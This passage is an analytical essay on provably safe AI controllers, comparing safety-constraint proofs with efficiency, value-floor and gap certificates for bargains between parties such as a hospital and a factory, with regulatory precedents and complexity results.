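In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann still includes bargaining on the programme's agenda, but the programme has cancelled the machine-learning work that bargaining solutions were supposed to support and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on verified safeguards less likely than before.

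The new thesis pays more attention to the people who rely on a proof. Ammann argues that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it", and wants proofs to remain convincing when one organisation passes them to another. A regulator who receives a company's safety proof needs good reason to believe it describes the system the company actually runs, and may have to check it without seeing confidential data. Ammann is mainly concerned with safety proofs, but a bargain between rivals creates the same needs.

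### Critch on jointly owned AI

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagines two nations that could build a powerful AI system together, or a couple who could buy one domestic robot. If they cannot agree on what the machine should do, each party gets its own. The couple's robots might then come into conflict, and the nations might enter an arms race that leaves less time to make either system safe. Critch expects easier bargaining to make joint ownership more likely, and therefore asks what form an efficient bargain must take.

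A policy is Pareto-optimal, in the weaker sense Critch uses, if no alternative is better for every party. Provided that the system can choose at random between policies at the start, a policy is Pareto-optimal in this sense exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected values. Every such policy therefore has weights that could form the core of a certificate, like the 5 and 12 in Nash's barter example, but somebody still has to prove that no permitted policy achieves a higher weighted sum.

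Critch, too, considers Pareto optimality alone an inadequate basis for a deal. A certificate for the Nash rule must use weights inversely proportional to the parties' gains. Hospital-first, with gains of 7 and 1, would need weights of 1 and 7. With those weights, its total is 14 and Shared's is 40, so Hospital-first's certificate fails. Shared has equal gains, so it needs equal weights, and its certificate passes with them.

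Critch's main theorem covers parties who disagree about how the world works. It shows that a Pareto-optimal policy must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. It must also change the parties' priorities as evidence comes in:

priority of party i after observations o ∝ wᵢ × Pᵢ(o)

Here wᵢ is the party's initial weight and Pᵢ(o) is the probability the party's beliefs assigned to the observations, given what the system did. The better a party's beliefs predict the observations, the more the system favours that party's interests.

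In Critch's example, a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, both get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour. A robot that kept fixed weights for Alice and Bob could not follow it. It would split the cake or favour the same person every time, so at least one of them would expect less than 27.

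The same thing could happen with the power supply. Suppose the two parties start with equal weights but have different forecasts of demand, and both expect the values in the table from each policy. On each of the first four days, the hospital's forecast assigns the observed demand a probability of 0.6 and the factory's assigns it 0.5, so the hospital's weight grows by a factor of 1.2 a day relative to the factory's. After the fourth day it is just over twice as large, and the weighted sum is higher for Hospital-first than for Shared. The factory accepted this possibility because it expected its own forecast to do better.

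The result depends heavily on what the parties believe. Alice and Bob cannot both be right about the cake. If red and green are equally likely, the bet gives each 15 on average, and both would have done better with half a cake. The policy they both preferred is then not Pareto-optimal under an accurate world model. Critch's theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. If they share one world model, as is usual in guaranteed-safe AI, the priorities stay fixed and ordinary weighted sums are enough. Otherwise, they have to decide whose beliefs a certificate should use before anyone can produce one.

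### Checking the result without trusting the operator

After the parties agree on a rule, somebody has to run the solver. Suppose the hospital does, because it owns the computers. The factory has proofs that its risk stays within the limit, but these proofs let the hospital choose any safe policy. A realistic system might have thousands of safe policies that slightly favour the hospital, and the hospital could choose one of them without invalidating any safety proof.

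If the agreement requires an efficiency certificate, the hospital loses that freedom, because no valid certificate for Hospital-first exists. The factory can check the certificate on its own computer, using a checker it chooses. This protects the factory even if the hospital is honest, since the solver's makers may have biased it by accident or an intruder may have tampered with it.

davidad made a similar argument for safety proofs. A footnote in the 2024 thesis suggests that even "mutually distrusting entities" might verify that a system meets its specification. The thesis also envisages a global mechanism through which different actors check certificates from each other's AI systems. Its subject is compliance with agreed norms, and a bargaining rule that the parties have signed could be one of those norms.

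Critch's theorem gives the factory another reason to want a certificate. Suppose the system switches from Shared to Hospital-first on the fifth day. The agreement may require this after four days of better forecasts from the hospital, but the factory would see the same switch if the hospital had secretly changed the weights. A certificate that covers the whole policy, including how it responds to evidence, would let the factory establish in advance which conditions would make such a switch legitimate. The factory could then check a log of the forecasts and observed demand to see whether those conditions had arisen.

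To check that Shared maximises the product of the gains, the factory would normally need to see the hospital's valuations, which the hospital may want to keep private. A zero-knowledge proof could let the factory check this without seeing the data behind it. The factory would learn that the policy follows from the valuations both parties had submitted, but not what the hospital had submitted. davidad says such proofs require a substantial but declining amount of computation. ARIA funds a separate team, from the University of Birmingham and the German research centre CISPA, to work on privacy-preserving verification of AI safety.

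### Whether an audit or a rerun would be enough

The factory might have simpler ways to catch a cheating operator, such as running the solver again. With the same program and inputs, a rerun would reveal that the hospital had replaced the answer, but it would not reveal the bug, because the faulty program would return Hospital-first again. A rerun also takes as much computing power as the original run. If the solver trains neural networks, two runs may return different policies even when nobody cheats, so a mismatch is weak evidence of cheating.

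Using a different solver is more promising. If it finds Shared, the factory can point out that Shared scores higher than Hospital-first under the agreed rule. Confirming this only requires evaluating the two policies, so nobody has to trust the factory's solver. The parties could formalize this by having the operator publish the inputs and the chosen policy, then giving anyone a month to submit a permitted policy with a higher score. They could use this procedure even when they can't get a proof about all the alternatives.

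An unsuccessful search for improvements proves little, and searching favours parties with more computing power. A hospital with a large budget would find most of the improvements that benefit it, while those that benefit the factory might go unnoticed. A certificate protects the weaker party better, since checking one usually takes far less computation than searching. That advantage is greatest when the parties cannot easily reverse a deployment, because a better policy found a year later may then be of no use to the factory.

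The factory could also ask for an independent audit. An auditor can test the assumptions behind a certificate, for example by checking whether the operator removed inconvenient policies from the permitted set, whether a party misreported its values, and whether the deployed system is the one the proof describes. The factory needs some form of audit even with a certificate, because an operator who cannot forge one might still obtain a valid certificate for Shared and then run Hospital-first. The certificate spares the auditor from judging whether the solver's answer follows from the inputs, which is probably the hardest task to do by inspection when the solver is an advanced AI.

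For a hospital and a factory in the same country, that may not justify the expense. They can appoint an auditor they both trust, and a court can order compensation if the auditor finds that the factory received too little. The argument for a certificate is stronger for Critch's two nations, which may not accept any common auditor and will hesitate to let foreign inspectors examine their computers. Each nation could run its own checker on the same certificate. They would still need to know that the jointly owned machine runs the certified policy. Ammann lists this problem as open, and it affects their safety proofs just as much.

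## Guaranteeing a minimum of benefit instead of an optimum

The two nations could check every safety proof for their jointly owned machine and still find the machine useless. A certificate of optimality would protect them from that, but so would weaker guarantees, such as a minimum benefit for each party or a proof that everyone does better than before. Someone who favours these weaker guarantees agrees that the proofs should cover benefit as well as harm, but only asks for enough benefit rather than the maximum.

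### Systems that never act

The do-nothing objection to constraint proofs is that an idle system would satisfy most of the constraints. The strength of this objection depends on how the specification measures harm. The formula in the 2024 Safeguarded AI thesis uses doing nothing as its baseline, so an idle system always passes. Under an absolute limit, an idle system passes only if the risk without it is already within the limit. For the patient whom outages would harm in 500 of 100,000 cases, doing nothing carries a risk of 0.005, which is five times the limit of 0.001.

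A system can also end up idle by accident. The same thesis describes a design that pairs a capable but untrusted controller with a simple backup. Before each action, a verifier must confirm that the backup could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over, and it only has to keep the system safe. If the verifier were always too slow, the backup would run the power supply all year. The safety proof would remain valid, but the hospital and the factory would have paid for a complex system that did no more for them than Hold.

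In the 2026 thesis, Ammann describes a similar combination of main controller, monitor and backup, and wants to certify the whole against both safety and performance specifications. A performance specification could set a minimum instead of an optimum, for example by requiring the main controller to be in charge 95% of the time or the factory to receive a certain amount of power.

### Safety and liveness

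Software engineers have the same problem, because a program can avoid every error by doing nothing. They therefore distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider formally defined liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985).

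They treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its possible runs belong to the set. When a run violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. With a liveness property it is never too late. Formally, P is a liveness property if

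for every finite beginning α there is a continuation β such that αβ belongs to P.

"The controller never disconnects the operating theatres" is a safety property, and "after every outage, power eventually returns" is a liveness property. A controller that never acts satisfies the safety property but violates the liveness property if restoring power requires it to act.

Engineers prove safety and liveness properties differently, but neither proof involves any other program. For safety, they look for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For liveness, they typically look for a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of faults still to repair.

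Engineers usually need to prove only that a program does its job, not that it is optimal. For a program that sorts a list, the safety part of correctness is that if the program finishes, the list is in order. A program stuck in an endless loop satisfies this, so engineers also prove that the program finishes, which is a liveness property. Together, the two proofs show that the program does its job, though a faster one may exist. Ruling that out would take a theorem about all sorting programs, which few users need.

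Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so the two kinds together cover any requirement that applies to each of a program's runs separately. Optimality depends on what other programs could do, so it is not such a requirement.

"Eventually" is too weak for a hospital, because a controller that restored power after a century would comply. With a deadline of one hour, the requirement becomes a safety property under the 1985 definitions, because any violation occurs at an identifiable moment, when the hour runs out. A guarantee of a minimum benefit by a certain date can therefore be the same kind of claim as a ban on harm. Limits on probabilities and averages fall outside these definitions, because they apply to the set of all possible runs rather than to each run, but Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" in a broader sense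 that includes them.

### A value floor for each party

The most direct answer to the do-nothing objection is a value floor, a guaranteed minimum of benefit for each party. The developer proves that

vᵢ(π) ≥ fᵢ

for every party i, where fᵢ is that party's floor, and adds this to the constraint proofs about harm. If the hospital and the factory each have a floor of 5, Shared is the only one of the four permitted policies that qualifies. Floors of 2 also admit Hospital-first and Factory-first. With floors of 7, no permitted policy is left. Only Aggressive gives both parties that much, and it breaks the factory's risk limit, so overambitious floors could create pressure to relax the limits on harm.

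Setting good floors therefore takes some knowledge of the Pareto frontier, but it need not be exact. For example, Shared is the only policy that meets any common floor above 2 and up to 6. The parties could start low and raise the floors until the developer can no longer find a policy that meets them. A failed search would not prove that no such policy exists. The certificates that Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz developed for Markov decision processes could in principle prove this, because they can cover claims about every policy.

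A floor is also easier to prove than an optimum when the values are uncertain. If each value in the table could be off by 1.5 either way, nobody could prove that Shared is the Nash solution. But Shared would still give each party at least 4.5, while each lopsided policy would give one party at most 3.5, so a floor of 4 would certify Shared and exclude the other two. As with risk, the modeller can err on the safe side, in this case by understating the benefit.

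The parties need to say whether a floor applies to averages or to actual outcomes. The fair coin toss between Hospital-first and Factory-first gives each party 5 on average, so it meets a floor of 5 on averages, but the loser receives 2. A floor on outcomes, such as a requirement that each party has at most a 0.01 probability of receiving less than 5, would exclude the coin toss.

A floor guarantees each party a minimum but doesn't determine how the remaining benefit is divided. With floors of 2, the hospital can take 8 and leave the factory with 2, and the developer can prove that this split is within the rules. Raising the floors narrows the range of permitted splits, but each party has a reason to exaggerate the minimum it needs.

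### Proven improvement on the status quo

The parties can set some floors without knowing the frontier, such as davidad's baseline of enough resources for everyone's previous standard of living. They know this level was attainable at least once because it is based on the past.

A slightly stronger rule requires proof that every party does better than under the existing arrangement. If that arrangement is Hold, then Shared, Hospital-first and Factory-first all pass, and only Hold fails. The developer has to model only the old and new policies. In the Open Agency Architecture post, davidad expressed a similar hope on a larger scale, that verified AI might become feasible soon enough for the switch to be a "strong Pareto improvement" for a coalition able to carry out the plan. As worded, this covers only the coalition's members.

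ARIA's 2024 programme set a related target for its machine-learning researchers, who were to train a controller with proven limits on risk and show in simulation that it outperformed controllers without such proofs and withstood adverse events better. davidad wanted to refute the claim that provably safe AI could not compete economically. Suitable applications therefore needed an existing controller for comparison, and the teams working on them were to design the benchmarks. ARIA dropped the target when it cancelled the machine-learning work, but Ammann still wants users to be able to evaluate the results against existing baselines.

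The target called for an experiment rather than a proof, and it concerned overall performance, which can improve while one party loses. If the existing arrangement gave the hospital and the factory 3 each, Hospital-first would raise the total from 6 to 10 but leave the factory with 2. A test applied to each party separately would reject Hospital-first and accept only Shared.

However, even the separate test preserves existing unfairness. Suppose the hospital now receives 7 and the factory 1. The lopsided Hospital-first policy passes because it improves on this for both, while the balanced Shared policy fails because it would reduce the hospital's value to 6. The test can also lock in new advantages. If both parties start from 1 and the developer happens to choose Hospital-first, the hospital's baseline rises to 8, and it could then use the test to block any move to Shared.

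### A limit on how much better the alternatives could be

The parties cannot learn from either of these guarantees how much benefit they are giving up. A gap certificate would limit that loss by proving that no permitted policy improves on the chosen one by more than a stated amount. If the chosen policy scores 90 and the solver can prove that no permitted policy scores above 96, the parties are giving up at most 6 points. The actual loss could be smaller, such as 1 point if the best permitted policy scores 91, but it cannot be larger if the model and the values are right.

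A method called branch and bound produces such ceilings. The solver divides the possible policies into groups and calculates a ceiling on the scores in each group. It discards every group whose ceiling is below the best score found so far, and subdivides the others. Whenever it stops, the highest remaining group ceiling, or the best score found if that is higher, is a ceiling for all policies. The parties can therefore decide in advance what gap between this ceiling and the best score found they will accept, and have the solver stop when it reaches that gap.

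The 2024 thesis lists branch-and-bound certificates among those that could help prove bounds on the probabilities of events. In the Open Agency Architecture, a certified branch-and-bound algorithm was to search for ways a policy could go wrong. Both uses concern the behaviour of a single policy. No proposal for guaranteed-safe AI appears to require a gap certificate for lost benefit, although such a certificate would use much the same technique.

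The result depends on which score the parties use:

- If the score is the total gain over the fallback, Hospital-first scores 8 and Shared 10, so Hospital-first passes with a permitted gap of 2. The factory nevertheless receives 4 less than it would under Shared.
- If the score is the Nash product, Hospital-first scores 7 and Shared 25, so the gap is 18.
- If the gap is the largest improvement that every party could receive at once, Hospital-first has no gap at all, because no permitted alternative is better for both parties. Hold has a gap of 5.

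A small gap in total benefit is thus a poor safeguard against unfairness. A small gap in the agreed bargaining score is a better one, but it requires the same agreement on values, fallback and rule as a certified optimum. It also remains a claim about every permitted policy, unlike a floor or a comparison with the status quo. However, the solver no longer has to prove exact optimality, which helps when that last step is the hardest.

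### What safety regulators compare

Regulators of dangerous industries also have to decide when a system is good enough. The simplest approach is a fixed limit, which they can check without comparing the system with alternatives. In Britain, for example, the limit on radiation doses for members of the public is 1 millisievert a year. *Radiological protection of people and the environment*, a set of regulatory principles, rules out any way of managing radioactive substances that would exceed the legal limits in normal operation.

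In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), considers fixed limits insufficient on their own. They often lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases, which make safety disproportionately expensive. Weighing costs against benefits avoids this problem but sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person. A third approach, requiring the best available technology everywhere, would force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as drug factories.

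HSE therefore combines the three. As a guideline, it regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, as unacceptable whatever the benefits, with rare exceptions. It regards a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. In practice the upper limits rarely matter, because the risk in most industries is much lower. For construction workers, for example, it was about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000.

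British employers who meet the limit must also reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains the test, which comes from the 1949 case *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble required is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. Between these extremes, the test is weighted towards safety. HSE's 2001 benchmark for preventing one death was about £1 million. A precaution that cost £2 million and prevented one death on average would therefore fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the law might still require it.

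ALARP does call for a comparison with alternatives. In most cases, inspectors compare an employer's precautions with recognised good practice. Where good practice does not settle the matter, as with some new technologies, the employer must consider what else could reduce the risk, though HSE stresses that this does not extend to every conceivable precaution. The duty resembles a gap certificate for risk, except that it covers only the improvements people have identified and rests on judgement instead of proof. In the earlier case of two equally useful policies with risks of 0.0009 and 0.0001, the employer would have to choose the safer policy once somebody had found it, because doing so would sacrifice no usefulness.

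A 2017 French decree requires any new metro, tram or similar system to be, overall, at least as safe for passengers, staff and third parties as existing or comparable systems. Developers can show this by following recognised standards, comparing the new system with an existing one, or analysing the risks directly, according to *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide by STRMTG, the state body that oversees such transport.

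The guide contains several protections against a weak baseline. The reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect, and developers must allow for changes in good practice since its design. Matching an unsatisfactory system is not enough. Developers may not count the lives saved when people switch from cars to the new tram, since that would let safety standards for trams decline. They also may not offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as hitting pedestrians. But these rules separate types of accident rather than groups of people, so they do not guarantee that each group will be no worse off.

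| Rule | What the system is compared with | Must anyone prove that no better option exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Only the limit | No |
| British ALARP duty | Good practice and further precautions | No, but the employer must justify rejecting a precaution |
| French equivalence rule | Standards, an existing system or a safety target | No |

France now also applies the equivalence rule to driverless road transport. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) explains that the law allows a dedicated safety study instead if no comparable system exists. Advanced AI systems may often need that exception, because a system that does something new has nothing comparable to match.

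These precedents show that regulators can demand more than a fixed limit without demanding an optimum. They offer less support for guarantees of benefit, because all three rules concern risk. Radiation protection goes somewhat further. The principles in *RPS G-2*, a guide from Australia's radiation safety agency (ARPANSA), limit the risk to each individual and also require activities that create radiation risks to yield an overall benefit. That would exclude a useless activity, but it does not entitle any particular person to a share of the benefit.

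A British inspector might still object to Hospital-first, because switching to Shared would lower the factory's risk from 0.0006 to 0.0002 with a modest loss for the hospital. If the two policies were equally safe, the inspector would have no grounds to object to the factory receiving 2 instead of 6.

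## What each proof must cover and what it costs

An inspector who objects to Hospital-first because Shared is safer needs figures for only two policies. To certify that Shared is the best available policy, the developer has to account for every permitted policy. For small world models in which the controller can observe everything, the two kinds of proof take about the same amount of work. For larger or only partly observable models, the efficiency certificate can take far more work or even be impossible to produce.

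### States a policy reaches and actions it never takes

A constraint proof can be a list of numbers. For policy π and party i, the developer supplies a number x(s) between 0 and 1 for every state s that π can reach. In states where the harm has already happened, x(s) is 1. In every other state, the number must satisfy

x(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, π) · x(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P is the probability of moving there under π. Each x(s) is then an upper bound on the probability of harm starting from s. The bound holds trivially for harm within zero steps, and the inequality extends it from any number of steps to one more. If x(start) ≤ δᵢ, the policy keeps within party i's limit.

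*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such proofs with a three-state model, which translates easily to the power supply. Suppose a fault occurs and each repair attempt is equally likely to succeed, cause a harmful outage or leave the fault in place. Let x be 0 after a successful repair, 1 after an outage and ½ while the fault remains. For a policy that keeps attempting repairs, the checker computes ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × ½ = ½. This proves that the probability of the fault leading to a harmful outage is at most ½.

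If the developer also claims that no other policy would be safer, the checker has to confirm that every available action leads to an average x of at least ½. Cutting the power causes an outage for certain, so its average is 1 and it passes. If the controller can also wait, which leaves the fault as it is, the average is ½ and waiting passes too. But a controller that waited forever would never cause an outage, so the claim is false even though every action passed. To catch such cases, Chatterjee and colleagues add a second number for each state, a step count that must be able to fall by at least one whichever action the controller takes. Waiting leaves the count unchanged, so the checker rejects the claim.

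Some claims about a single policy also need a step count, such as a lower bound on benefit (for example, that power returns with probability at least 0.99). An upper bound on the highest probability that any policy can achieve needs only an inequality for every action.

An efficiency certificate is a ceiling of this sort. It consists of a weight wᵢ for each party's value, a multiplier μᵢ for each party's risk, and a number B. The weights add up to 1, and no weight or multiplier is negative. Writing rᵢ(π) for the risk that policy π poses to party i, the checker confirms for every alternative π that

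Σ wᵢ · vᵢ(π) − Σ μᵢ · (rᵢ(π) − δᵢ) ≤ B

The multipliers penalize a policy for exceeding a risk limit and reward it for staying below one. A policy within all the limits is never penalized, so its weighted value cannot exceed B. If the chosen policy's weighted value equals B and all the weights are positive, it is Pareto-optimal. If its weighted value is g below B, no permitted policy can give every party more than g extra.

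The certificate doesn't have to list the policies one by one. In a model with many steps, it can assign a number x(s) to each state and use one inequality for each action a available there:

x(s) ≥ Σ (wᵢ · vᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ · hᵢ(s, a)) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′)

Here vᵢ(s, a) is the value that party i gets from the action at that step, and hᵢ(s, a) is the probability that the action harms party i. If the process ends after a fixed time and x is 0 from then on, B can be x(start) + Σ μᵢδᵢ. Baier and colleagues (2024) prove a closely related result for policies that must reach several goals, each with at least a given probability. If no policy can do this, suitable weights and state numbers always exist. Their proof uses Farkas' lemma, which pairs systems of linear inequalities so that exactly one system in each pair has a solution.

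The controller that decides, for each hour of the day, which of the two buildings to serve first has more than 16 million possible schedules. If only the hour matters, there are 24 states with two actions each, so an efficiency certificate needs 48 inequalities, while a constraint proof for one schedule needs 24. Adding a battery with ten charge levels raises the number of states to 240. If the charge changes predictably, a fixed schedule still passes through only 24 of them, but the efficiency certificate may have to cover all 240, which would take 480 inequalities. With 100 settings each hour instead of two, it could need 24,000.

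### How a lottery overtakes Shared

Suppose the developer may choose among all five policies by lottery, as in the earlier coin toss between Hospital-first and Factory-first. A lottery that selects Shared with probability 0.8 and Aggressive with probability 0.2 gives each party 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6. The factory's risk is 0.8 × 0.0002 + 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.00096, which is within its limit of 0.001, and the hospital's risk is 0.00026. Shared gives each party only 6, so it is no longer Pareto-optimal, but the proofs that it meets each party's safety constraints still hold.

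The developer can still certify how far Shared is from the best lottery. Give the two parties weights of ½ each, set the multiplier on the factory's risk to about 789.5, and leave the hospital's multiplier at 0. The five policies then score as follows:

| Policy | Average value | Factory risk minus limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1 | −0.0009 | 1.71 |
| Hospital-first | 5 | −0.0004 | 5.32 |
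| Shared | 6 | −0.0008 | 6.63 |
| Factory-first | 5 | −0.0009 | 5.71 |
| Aggressive | 9 | +0.0030 | 6.63 |

A lottery's score is an average of these scores, so no lottery can score above 6.63. The average value of a safe lottery is at most its score, so no safe lottery can give both parties more than 6.63, which is about 0.63 more than each gets from Shared. The multiplier comes from setting the scores of Shared and Aggressive equal, but the checker only has to calculate five scores.

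The same ceiling identifies the Nash solution when lotteries are allowed. If the average value is at most 6.63, then the average of the two gains over the fallback is at most 5.63, and the product of those gains is at most about 31.7. A lottery with about 79% Shared and 21% Aggressive reaches that product, while Shared alone gives 25. The lottery also raises the factory's risk to its limit.

The factory may object to this reading of its limit. If the developer draws once for the whole year, there is a 21% chance that the factory will spend the year under Aggressive, with a risk of 0.004. The factory could insist that the limit hold for every outcome of the draw. No lottery could then include Aggressive, and Shared would be Pareto-optimal again. Until the parties agree on a reading, no one can say whether an efficiency certificate for Shared exists, but Shared's constraint proofs are valid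 on either reading.

Without lotteries, Shared is Pareto-optimal, but weights and multipliers alone can't prove it if the certificate also has to account for Aggressive. With equal weights, the lowest ceiling they can establish on the average value is 6.63, because they treat the policies as if the developer could mix them. To close the gap, the solver has to split the problem into two cases. Either the developer uses Aggressive, which breaks the factory's limit, or it uses one of the other policies, none of which has an average value above 6. Each additional yes-or-no decision can double the number of cases. This growth is the usual difficulty with integer programming, where some decisions have no intermediate values. The certificate has to cover every case the solver needed, so its length is hard to predict.

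### When certificates become long or cease to exist

Computers can find both kinds of proof efficiently when the controller always knows the current state. Baier and colleagues use linear programming, whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. But the model may be huge, because each independent on/off switch doubles the number of states, so 24 switches give nearly 17 million.

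Once the developer has fixed a policy, it can prove each party's safety constraint separately, so 20 parties need 20 proofs. A proof of efficiency has to consider all the parties together because an action that helps one may hurt another. It may also need a model that records which parties have already been harmed. For 20 parties, this could multiply the model's number of states by 2²⁰, or about a million.

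In their 2025 sequel, Baier and colleagues find a similar imbalance for requirements over unlimited time. To prove that a controller can satisfy several such requirements at once by staying in some part of the model, it is enough to show that part, and the proof grows only linearly with the size of the model. Proving that no such part exists can require a certificate that grows exponentially with the number of requirements. Deciding whether such a part exists is NP-complete, so if every negative answer had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP equals coNP, which would mean that whenever a problem's positive answers have short proofs, its negative answers do too.

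The difference is largest when the controller cannot see the full state, for example because no sensor shows which transformer is about to fail. Checking a given controller is still straightforward if its memory is finite, because the developer can combine the memory with the model and check the result like any other system. If the controller has five memory states and the model has 1,000 states, there are 5,000 combinations, each with one inequality to check.

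Finding the best controller is harder. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can always determine whether there is a plan that succeeds with more than a given probability, if plans can be any length. Accepting an approximate answer does not help in general, because no algorithm can always tell whether the best achievable probability is above two thirds or below one third, even when it is known to be one or the other.

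Some true statements of optimality have no checkable certificate, so neither faster computers nor better search could find one. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), an algorithm can eventually find a good enough plan if there is one, but it may run forever if there is none. Suppose that, whenever no plan beat the target, a checkable certificate confirmed it. A computer could then go through all plans and all possible certificates in turn until it found either a successful plan or a valid certificate. It would therefore always determine whether any plan beats the target, which Madani and colleagues showed to be impossible.

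The developer might try to avoid the problem by comparing Shared only with controllers that someone could actually build. Requiring finite memory is not enough, as *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) points out, because it sets no upper limit on how much memory an alternative might use. A fixed limit makes the comparison possible in principle, but the number of alternatives grows quickly. With five memory states, four possible sensor readings and two actions, there are already 10²⁰ deterministic controllers.

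These results cover the worst case over all possible models, and the hospital and the factory could avoid the impossible part of the problem because their risk limits apply to a single year. A controller that acts once an hour makes 8,760 decisions in a year, and planning for a fixed number of steps is always solvable in principle. If the state is partly hidden, however, this planning is PSPACE-complete. That puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and solving it could take an enormous amount of time. Discounting the distant future also helps, because the solver can ignore everything after some date and calculate how large the resulting error could be.

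A gap certificate is another option. A controller with access to the full state would do at least as well as one that relies on sensors, so a ceiling for the fully observed model is also a ceiling for the real one. If that ceiling were 7.5 and Shared gave each party 6, the parties would know that they could not both gain more than 1.5. The true gap might well be zero, since a sensor-based controller may be unable to match one with full access.

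### Running times in published experiments

Baier and colleagues' 2024 experiments allow a direct comparison between proving that some policy meets several requirements and proving a matching claim about every policy. The models describe network protocols and standard computer science problems. The times below are averages for solving the linear programs.

| Model | States | Some policy | Every policy |
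|---|---|---|---|
| Shared coin protocol | 656 | 0.028 s | 0.031 s |
| Client and server protocol | 10,610 | 0.070 s | 0.051 s |
| FireWire network protocol | 14,727 | 0.076 s | 0.515 s |
| Dining philosophers | 956 | 0.047 s | 0.874 s |
| Sensor network | 7,860 | 0.609 s | 0.900 s |

Proving the claim about every policy took up to about 19 times as long as proving the claim about some policy in these models, but no average solving time in the study exceeded two seconds. Building the model usually took longer than solving. In one network example, building took 72 seconds and solving for the certificate took about a twentieth of a second. The comparison probably understates the advantage of constraint proofs, because the "some policy" program must also find a suitable policy. A developer who already has one can skip that search.

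The 2025 sequel measures how much longer it takes to produce a certificate than just to compute the answer. For many of its 165 test cases, certification at most doubled the running time, but a few took much longer. One step identifies the parts of the model in which a controller can remain forever, and certifying that step added less than 25% to the running time in about 88% of the models tested. The worst cases had more than 15 million states or very many such parts.

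Chatterjee and colleagues used a larger collection of models but certified only one quantity at a time. With exact arithmetic, producing a certificate typically took at most twice as long as computing the answer without one. With a faster approximate method, it took about 1.5 to 4 times as long. Together, one exact and one approximate method solved and certified 396 of 447 cases. They also wrote a separate checker and formally proved it correct. The checker usually finished within 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states. Above ten million states, the programs that produce the certificates usually exceeded the 15-minute limit.

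These checks showed that the standard approximate method often produced invalid certificates because of tiny rounding errors. They also helped the researchers find bugs in their own code.

An efficiency certificate is practical to compute for a fully observed model with a few hundred thousand states, so the computation required is a weak reason to do without one. The experiments provide less guidance about AI controllers that depend on large neural networks, because they all used models small enough to list state by state. Even constraint proofs may be infeasible for such controllers. Ammann accepts that it may not be feasible to find an explicit proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, which is why the programme is interested in learned certificates.

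### Why caution works for risk limits but not for comparisons

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the safety specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. A constraint proof remains sound under such a model. Shared would still pass if its risks were quadrupled.

The same caution can make an efficiency certificate wrong, because exaggerated risks can rule out a better alternative that is actually safe. Quadrupling the risks raises Aggressive's risk to the factory from 0.004 to 0.016, so a mixture with Shared counts as safe only if it uses Aggressive at most about 1.3% of the time, instead of 21%. The ceiling falls from 6.63 to about 6.04. The developer could then certify that the parties are giving up at most 0.04 each, when a lottery that is actually safe would give each of them 0.63 more.

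To certify the gap soundly, the modeller has to err in the opposite direction, understating the risks of the alternatives and taking care not to understate their value. If the true risks could be as low as half those in the table, the ceiling rises to about 7.42 and the certified gap to 1.42, more than twice what it would be if the table were exact. A developer who wants both guarantees thus needs a cautious model to prove that Shared is safe and an optimistic one to limit how much better anything else could be. If the uncertainty is large, the certified gap may be too wide to be of much use.

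Planning for the worst case does not solve the problem either. Suppose the model leaves open whether a human operator will panic during an alarm. One policy gives each party 5 in either case, while another gives each party 4 if the operator panics and 9 otherwise. A developer could prove that the first policy has the better worst case. But if the operator stays calm, that policy gives each party 4 less than the other would. A gap certificate that holds in every case would have to allow for this difference of 4.

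Experience with the running system is also more useful for constraint proofs than for efficiency proofs. Ammann wants monitors to check whether new observations fit the mathematical model. While Shared is running, such a monitor can reveal errors about the states that Shared reaches. It may reveal nothing about Aggressive, which nobody runs. If Aggressive's true risk to the factory were 0.002 instead of 0.004, the best safe lottery would give each party about 1.33 more than Shared. The certificate limiting the gap to 0.63 would then be wrong, and years of data from Shared might not reveal the error. Tests in a simulator could help, but only if the simulator is accurate for actions the operators have avoided.

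### How far AI proof search lowers the cost

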